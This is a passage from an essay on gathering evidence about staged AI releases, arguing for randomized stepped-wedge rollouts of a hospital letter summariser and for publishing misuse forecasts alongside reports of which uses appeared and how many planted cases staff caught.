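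Developers could produce better evidence with fairly little extra effort. If 20 hospitals want the summariser and the developer can only install it in 10 at a time, it can choose the first 10 at random and compare them with the other 10 over the next six months. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial when they repeat it until everyone has the treatment. It would work well for finding out whether patients suffer when doctors stop reading the original letters, but badly for measuring forgery, because a forger with access through one hospital can put any hospital's name on a letter. Forged letters would therefore turn up in both groups and make the difference look smaller than it is.

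For misuse, the developer can instead publish a forecast before the stage begins, listing the uses it expects, a range for each, and the conditions for widening access. Afterwards, whatever the result, it can publish which uses appeared and what share of planted cases its staff caught. OpenAI's 2022 account includes part of this, comparing what the company had expected with what it found. If a dozen developers published both reports for every release, readers could begin to count how often a first stage reveals a use missing from the list.
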